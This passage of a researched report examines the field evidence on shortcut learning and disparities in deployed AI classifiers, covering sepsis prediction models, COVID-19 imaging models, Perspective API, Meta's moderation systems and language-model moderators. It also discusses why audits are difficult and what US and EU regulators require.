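Their result for lactate is harder to interpret. When the data were restricted to the time before the first lactate order, the AUC was 0.75 instead of 0.89, which could mean the model relies on that order. But a measure of precision rose from 0.24 to 0.38, so the restriction may instead have left a sicker group, in which sepsis is more common but harder to detect.

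Measured accuracy also depends on which scores are evaluated. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) reports results from Tufts Medicine, which used the general version without local training. The AUC was 0.86 using each patient's highest score, but 0.62 when each hourly score was used to predict sepsis within the next eight hours, with about 24 false alerts for every true one. Locally trained versions did better on similar hourly tests in the other two studies.

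Even an alert that comes before the onset of sepsis may come later than doctors would start treatment. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions of eight real cases and recommended starting antibiotics an average of seven hours before the Sepsis-3 onset. The evidence against the first version still matters because more than 100 health care organisations were using it in August 2025, compared with 95 using the second.

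### COVID-19 imaging models in hospitals

There is no comparable evidence for the COVID-19 X-ray models. DeGrave, whose experiments showed that such models relied on laterality markers, thought the models were rarely or never used clinically. Any claim that the shortcut harmed patients is therefore an inference from laboratory work.

It is also hard to confirm that flawed models were rarely used. In July 2021, MIT Technology Review reported that some hospitals had signed non-disclosure agreements with makers of medical AI, and that doctors sometimes said they weren't allowed to name the software they used. A hospital could therefore have used a flawed model without outside researchers knowing. The skin-cancer network that treated ink as a sign of melanoma was an approved product, but the evidence of that error also comes from an experiment rather than from patients' care.

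### Perspective API

Outside researchers have studied Perspective more than any other moderation tool. Jigsaw launched it in 2017 as a free service. Its users included the New York Times, Vox Media and the comment-section company OpenWeb. Jigsaw (2021) reported 500 million requests a day. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) found 241 papers that used or studied it. In some of them, researchers used Perspective to filter the training text of language models and then to grade the finished models, so its errors could affect both steps.

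*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* summarises a 2021 study of tweets by prominent American drag queens. Many of their accounts scored as more toxic than those of white nationalists. The researchers attributed this to the mock insults that drag queens use among themselves to cope with hostility.

Whether those scores were wrong depends on what the tool is for. Jigsaw defined a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one likely to make people leave a discussion. The scores may have fit that definition, since a playful insult can look rude out of context and a white nationalist can write politely. But a site that used them to find hate speech would have been badly misled.

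The audit alone can't identify the cue, because the two groups wrote about different things. Controlled tests make it plausible that the shortcut is based on particular words. Jigsaw's researchers had found that early models gave high scores to harmless sentences containing "gay". On a separate set of sentences written for testing, four models, including two commercial moderation services, marked most harmless uses of reclaimed slurs as hateful. They made almost no mistakes on harmless swearing, so they had not learned to flag every rude word.

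Hartmann and colleagues conclude that outsiders could measure disparities in the released product but not trace their causes, because Jigsaw did not adequately document its annotators and data sources. Jigsaw also retrained the model without numbering the versions. When researchers rescored one collection of prompts with a later version, about 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way. Sap and colleagues' test with harmless African American English phrases therefore describes the product as it was in 2019 and may not describe later versions.

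The effect on people who wrote the posts also depends on whether a website deleted high-scoring comments automatically or showed them to a moderator first. None of these audits covers how websites handled these comments.

Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* sets December 31, 2026 as Perspective's last day of service and cites lower demand for a standalone tool. After that, researchers will no longer be able to run the most direct test for a shortcut, which is to reword a sentence and see how the score changes. They will still be able to look for disparities in the Perspective scores that Hartmann and colleagues have released for 5.9 million pieces of text.

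### Facebook's internal research

Companies can study their own removals, but outsiders usually learn the results only through leaks. In November 2021, The Washington Post described internal Facebook documents about hate speech. According to one from April 2020, roughly 90% of the posts subject to removal as hate speech expressed contempt or disgust for white people or men. Meanwhile, the company's systems often missed the most derogatory racist content.

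The disparity is documented, but it has not been shown to result from a shortcut. Facebook's rules treated attacks on all races alike, so a classifier that applied them perfectly could still have removed many insults aimed at white people. Short, formulaic insults may also have been easier for the classifiers to detect than racist abuse that used images or coded language. The press accounts don't include a test that would distinguish between these explanations.

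According to an earlier leak, reported by NBC News in July 2020, Facebook researchers had studied a proposed set of rules for automatically disabling Instagram accounts. Under those rules, users whose activity suggested they were Black were about 50% more likely to lose their accounts than users whose activity suggested they were white. The report did not establish whether the gap came from dialect, differences in what people posted or something else.

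Another disparity involved language. *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay—Accountability Must Keep Pace* (York and McSherry, 2026) cites a leaked figure on errors by Meta's algorithms for detecting terrorist content. Politico reported in 2021 that the algorithms wrongly deleted non-violent Arabic posts 77% of the time. That could mean that 77% of the deletions were wrong or that 77% of the non-violent posts were deleted, and it doesn't show what caused the errors.

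### Posts about experiences of racism

In *People who share encounters with racism are silenced online by humans and machines*, Lee, Gligorić and colleagues (2024) studied real posts from a neighbourhood social network. Five widely used moderation algorithms, including then-recent language models, disproportionately flagged posts in which users described being targets of racism, as did people.

The algorithms' errors are consistent with a familiar shortcut. People describing a racist incident often have to mention race or repeat an insult, and a classifier that reacts to those words will mistake the description for abuse. But the finding about human users suggests another explanation, that the algorithms learned from people who objected to the same posts. As with dialect, both explanations could be true. The study found a disparity on real posts but did not isolate its cause.

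This study comes closer to showing harm than most of the research on dialect. In a follow-up experiment, Black Americans who saw such a post suppressed viewed the community and their place in it more negatively. Rewording the platform's guidelines also made people less likely to flag these posts, which suggests that both the model and the instructions given to human moderators matter.

### Language models as moderators

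Language models are replacing older classifiers. On a support page for the forum software Discourse, users who asked what to do after Perspective closed were advised to use a general language model. Meta's Oversight Board has been collecting comments on the practice. *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation*, submitted in October 2026 by CyberWell, a group that monitors online antisemitism, lists the need to interpret context among the problems that remain.

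*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* tested five open systems in 11 languages, ranging from a keyword list to two recent language models built for moderation. The test paired hateful messages with harmless ones that looked similar. In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system was worse than a typical native speaker at telling them apart. The more capable systems did better in nine languages but performed close to chance in Arabic and in Hindi written in the Latin alphabet.

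This is recent evidence that moderation systems still judge messages partly by their wording. It comes from test sentences rather than posts on a platform, and two of the three researchers work for the company Tuteliq. The weak results in Arabic and Hindi could also reflect a lack of training data, which would mean the systems failed to learn the languages rather than learned a misleading cue.

Some of the gravest documented harms from systems in use seem to reflect neglect of a language community rather than shortcut learning. Amnesty International reported in 2023 that during the war in northern Ethiopia, Meta's systems failed to detect and respond properly to content targeting Tigrayans while its algorithms amplified it.

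The studies described here can't show how often a language model's shortcut leads to a wrongful removal in daily use, because they lack records of a platform's own decisions, including the posts it left up.

### Why field evidence is scarce

Commercial secrecy is the most obvious obstacle to auditing these systems. Outsiders can seldom see a product's training data, and a company can change the model between audits. Even researchers inside a hospital may have the model's scores but be unable to retrain it on different data, which Zech and colleagues did with their pneumonia networks.

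A harder problem is that there is often no correct answer to compare a system's output with. Under Sepsis-3, a patient counts as having sepsis only if staff ordered both a culture and antibiotics, so a patient whose sepsis everybody missed is recorded as not having it. Moderators tend to review posts that a system or a user has flagged, so their reviews reveal some of the false alarms but few of the hateful posts that the system missed.

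People's reactions to a system can also change the data used to judge it. Suppose a sepsis model flags 100 patients, 20 of whom would have met the definition of sepsis anyway. If the alerts prompt doctors to order cultures and antibiotics for ten others whose organs are failing for a different reason, those ten also meet the definition. The model then appears to be right 30% of the time instead of 20%, although its predictions are the same. Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge this risk in their study, but sepsis rates did not change noticeably after the new version arrived, which makes a large effect less likely.

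Human reviewers can correct the errors a shortcut causes, but they can also hide the shortcut. A doctor may ignore a bad alert and a moderator may restore a wrongly flagged post, so a model's error doesn't always cause harm. A moderator may also make the same mistake as the model, as the posts about racism suggest. If a record contains only the final decision, you can't tell a good model from a bad one whose errors a reviewer caught.

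Hospitals can avoid some of these problems by running a model silently before they use it, as the Boston and Tufts researchers did, so that its scores can't influence treatment. But a silent test doesn't show how staff will respond to alerts. Hospitals need a trial like MetroHealth's to learn that.

### What regulators ask of makers

US and EU regulators ask for some of this evidence, though more from medical companies than from platforms. In draft guidance from January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration recommends that makers of AI-enabled medical devices test them on data independent of the training data and report results for relevant patient subgroups. A federal rule also requires developers of certified health-record software to give hospitals information on the external validation and fairness of the predictive tools they supply, but the health department proposed dropping this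 requirement in December 2025. The EU's AI Act requires that data for high-risk systems reflect the setting where people will use them, and that the instructions state, where appropriate, how well the systems perform for specific groups. For medical devices, these duties apply from August 2027 at the earliest. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, the largest platforms must publish indicators of their automated moderation's accuracy for each official EU language. The Act doesn't require the same figures for dialects or groups of users, so a platform could comply without revealing a disparity like the one in African American English.
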